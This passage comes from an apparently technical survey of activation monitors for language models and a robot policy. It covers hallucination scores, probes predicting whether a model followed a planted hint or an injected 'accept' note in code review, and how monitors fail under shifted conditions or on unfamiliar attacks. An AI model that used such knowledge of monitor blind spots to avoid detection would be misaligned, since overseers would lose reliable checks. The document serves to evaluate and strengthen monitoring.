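Raimondi and colleagues argue that when a text conflicts with information stored in the model, the activations have to represent both the claim and some sign of doubt or contradiction. They prove that the score rises if the doubt adds strong directions at right angles to the existing ones. The proof does not show that real models represent doubt in this way, and a long or varied text can also add directions. The score cannot exceed the number of tokens (4 for a four-token text), so differences in length may explain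 part of the results.

The table gives results for texts with factual errors (FAVA) and for summaries that may go beyond their source (RAGTruth). The last column is the share of hallucinated texts that the D-Score catches when it flags about 5% of texts without hallucinations.

| Model and dataset | Best confidence measure, AUROC | D-Score, AUROC | D-Score, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, FAVA | 0.569 | 0.629 | 13.2% |
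| Llama-3 8B, FAVA | 0.569 | 0.670 | 18.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, FAVA | 0.552 | 0.639 | 13.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.540 | 0.573 | 12.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, RAGTruth | not tested | 0.615 | 12.9% |
| Vicuna 7B, RAGTruth | not tested | 0.602 | 13.7% |

The D-Score carries some information about errors, and it beat the confidence measures wherever the researchers compared them, but it is a weak monitor. If 100 of 1,000 texts contain a hallucination, a monitor matching the best result in the table would catch 18 of them and raise 45 false alarms. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best for each model. On one model, nearby layers and values of τ gave similar results, so a developer might not lose much by choosing them in advance. The study did not compare the D-Score with a trained probe.

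Raimondi and colleagues expected the score to work best on errors that the model can recognise. They asked each model whether each text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model had failed to recognise. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3, but only from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna, and it did not rise for Llama-2. Even the Llama-3 result is less useful than it looks, because an operator could have caught these errors by asking the model.

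A model's uncertainty may show more clearly across several answers than within one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and computed the entropy-based effective rank of the ten activation vectors (*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*). The effective rank is 1 if all ten vectors are the same, and reaches its maximum of 10 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. If nine are the same and the tenth is equally long but at right angles to them, the singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1 and the effective rank is about 1.75.

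Across three models, effective rank's average AUROC ranged from 0.755 to 0.777, only 0.002 to 0.005 higher than semantic entropy's. Semantic entropy uses the same ten answers but needs a second model to compare their meanings. Effective rank is therefore useful here mostly because it measures disagreement with less compute. The labels again came from word overlap. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the effective rank will be low and the monitor will miss the error.

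### Where access to the original computation helps

The trained probes did much better than the geometric scores, but a high AUROC does not show what a probe relies on. The probe may use traces of how the model reached its decision, or only information that any reader could get from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

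In one experiment, four models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The models answered each prompt with and without a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The analysis included only cases where the model agreed with the hint when it was present. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

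The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the model had answered. It could read the activations from the whole conversation but could not change them. Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original activations and three others on altered versions of the conversation:

- One version paraphrased the anecdote.
- Another kept the exact text but put the whole conversation into a single message.
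- A third kept the text and format but added an opening instruction that described the conversation as a replay.

Each alteration makes the model compute different activations, but all four monitors had to predict the behaviour of the original run. If the altered versions work as well, the monitor does not need the activations that produced the decision. The table gives the AUROCs for the monitors and for two methods that need no training. The answer margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's two possible answers. The assumption is that if the model gave the hinted answer only slightly more probability than the other, it probably needed the hint.

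| Method | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

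The original activations gave the best result in every model, but their advantage over the strongest altered version was at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the advantage was 0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most of the information the monitor needed was therefore available from the same words in a different context. Paraphrasing lowered the result much more, by between 0.07 and 0.10.

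Oldfield and colleagues then looked separately at cases whose label changed under paraphrase. In these cases, the model followed the hint under both wordings, but its answer without the hint depended on the wording. They made up between 13% and 17% of the test cases:

| Model | Test cases | Label changes under paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 985 | 172 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1,010 | 153 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 937 | 126 |
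| Gemma 4 31B | 858 | 131 |

Every method did worse on inputs where the model's decision is sensitive to wording. The answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these inputs than on the rest. The monitor with the original activations had the highest average AUROC in all four models, and its lead was often much larger than the small one it had on the full test set.

Such an effect is easy to miss in an overall score. If one monitor is 10 percentage points more accurate than another on 15% of cases and equally accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is only 1.5 points higher.

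The subset is useful for evaluating monitors, but an operator cannot use it to decide when to trust one. To find out whether a case belongs to the subset, the operator has to run the model without the hint, and that run already shows whether the hint changed the answer. The experiment also does not show why the original activations help.

A second task shows how much a simple baseline's performance can depend on the setting. The models reviewed code changes, some with a planted note telling them to accept. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. On Qwen3 14B, the answer margin fell to an AUROC of 0.56, while the monitor with the original activations reached 0.94. On Gemma 4 12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference too small to be conclusive.

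The idea of examining disagreements comes from *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do. On most questions, the two models are both right or both wrong, so a probe on either one can succeed by recognising hard questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, about 20% of the data, can show whether a probe detects something specific to its model.

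### A high score with many false alarms

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests whether a probe can warn that a robot is about to fail. The OpenVLA model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, it attempted each of five tasks 20 times under each condition. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts under normal conditions and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe on the model's activations at each step to recognise the last steps before a failure.

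On failed episodes with the black rectangle, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496. But the probe's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.352. This measure is roughly a monitor's average precision as its threshold falls and it catches more failures. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of steps that come just before a failure.

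The two figures are compatible because such steps are rare, and rarity lowers precision but leaves AUROC unchanged, as in the earlier base-rate example.

The AUROC also came only from failed episodes, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would interrupt a robot in normal conditions. Mahato and Ren set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from undisturbed runs. The probe then gave an average of 3.32 new warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot often fails even with a clear view. But an operator facing three warnings per episode would probably soon ignore them.

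Then Mahato and Ren applied the same probe, without retraining, to episodes where the camera image shifted. The AUROC fell to 0.689 and the area under the precision-recall curve to 0.062. The probe had probably learned something about the black rectangle, or about the particular episodes, as well as about failure. The training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions, so even the 0.972 does not show how well the probe would do on new episodes. The AUROC also varied by layer, with 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16.

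### A monitor's score is also an average

Averages over a dataset can hide what happens on single inputs, and AUROC is itself an average, taken over all pairs of a bad case and a harmless one. Suppose the bad cases fall into groups with shares a_g, and the harmless ones into groups with shares b_h. If A_gh is the AUROC for bad cases from group g and harmless cases from group h, the overall AUROC is

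$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \sum_h a_g\, b_h\, A_{gh}$$

If a monitor detects a familiar kind of attack with an AUROC of 0.99 but does no better than guessing on a new kind, and the new kind makes up 10% of attacks, its overall AUROC is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.941. Reporting the AUROC for each kind separately would reveal the failure that this high overall score hides. The formula also explains how the medical probes of Vankadaru and colleagues could score well by recognising datasets, since many of the pairs compared questions from different datasets.

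Reporting results at a fixed threshold can change which monitor looks better. On Llama-3's summaries, the D-Score had an AUROC of 0.615, higher than the 0.550 of an older score based on the same activations. But at a false-positive rate of about 5%, the older score caught 15.8% of the hallucinated summaries and the D-Score caught 12.9%. An operator who could tolerate few false alarms might prefer the monitor with the lower AUROC. In the experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, the advantage of the original activations looked larger at a fixed threshold. On Qwen3 32B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 with the original activations and 0.82 with the best altered version.

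Testing a monitor under changed conditions shows whether it has learned to detect what it was meant to, and the result can depend on the task. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained monitors to detect when small language models relied on a hint. The monitors kept most of their accuracy on a new set of mathematics problems but got worse on a new set of everyday questions. Some of the models reasoned in readable text and others in vectors that people cannot read. This difference, a property of the whole model, mattered less than the task and whether the monitor could access the activations.

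A change in conditions can also ruin a threshold without affecting the AUROC. Suppose a monitor flags scores above 0.5, and a new camera adds 0.3 to every score. The ranking of the inputs stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but every harmless input that used to score between 0.2 and 0.5 now causes a false alarm. Developers therefore need to measure error rates at the old threshold under the new conditions, as well as the AUROC.

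The most important subsets are often small, so measurements on them can be imprecise. If a monitor catches all 20 known examples of a rare attack, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. With only five examples, it could be as low as 55%.
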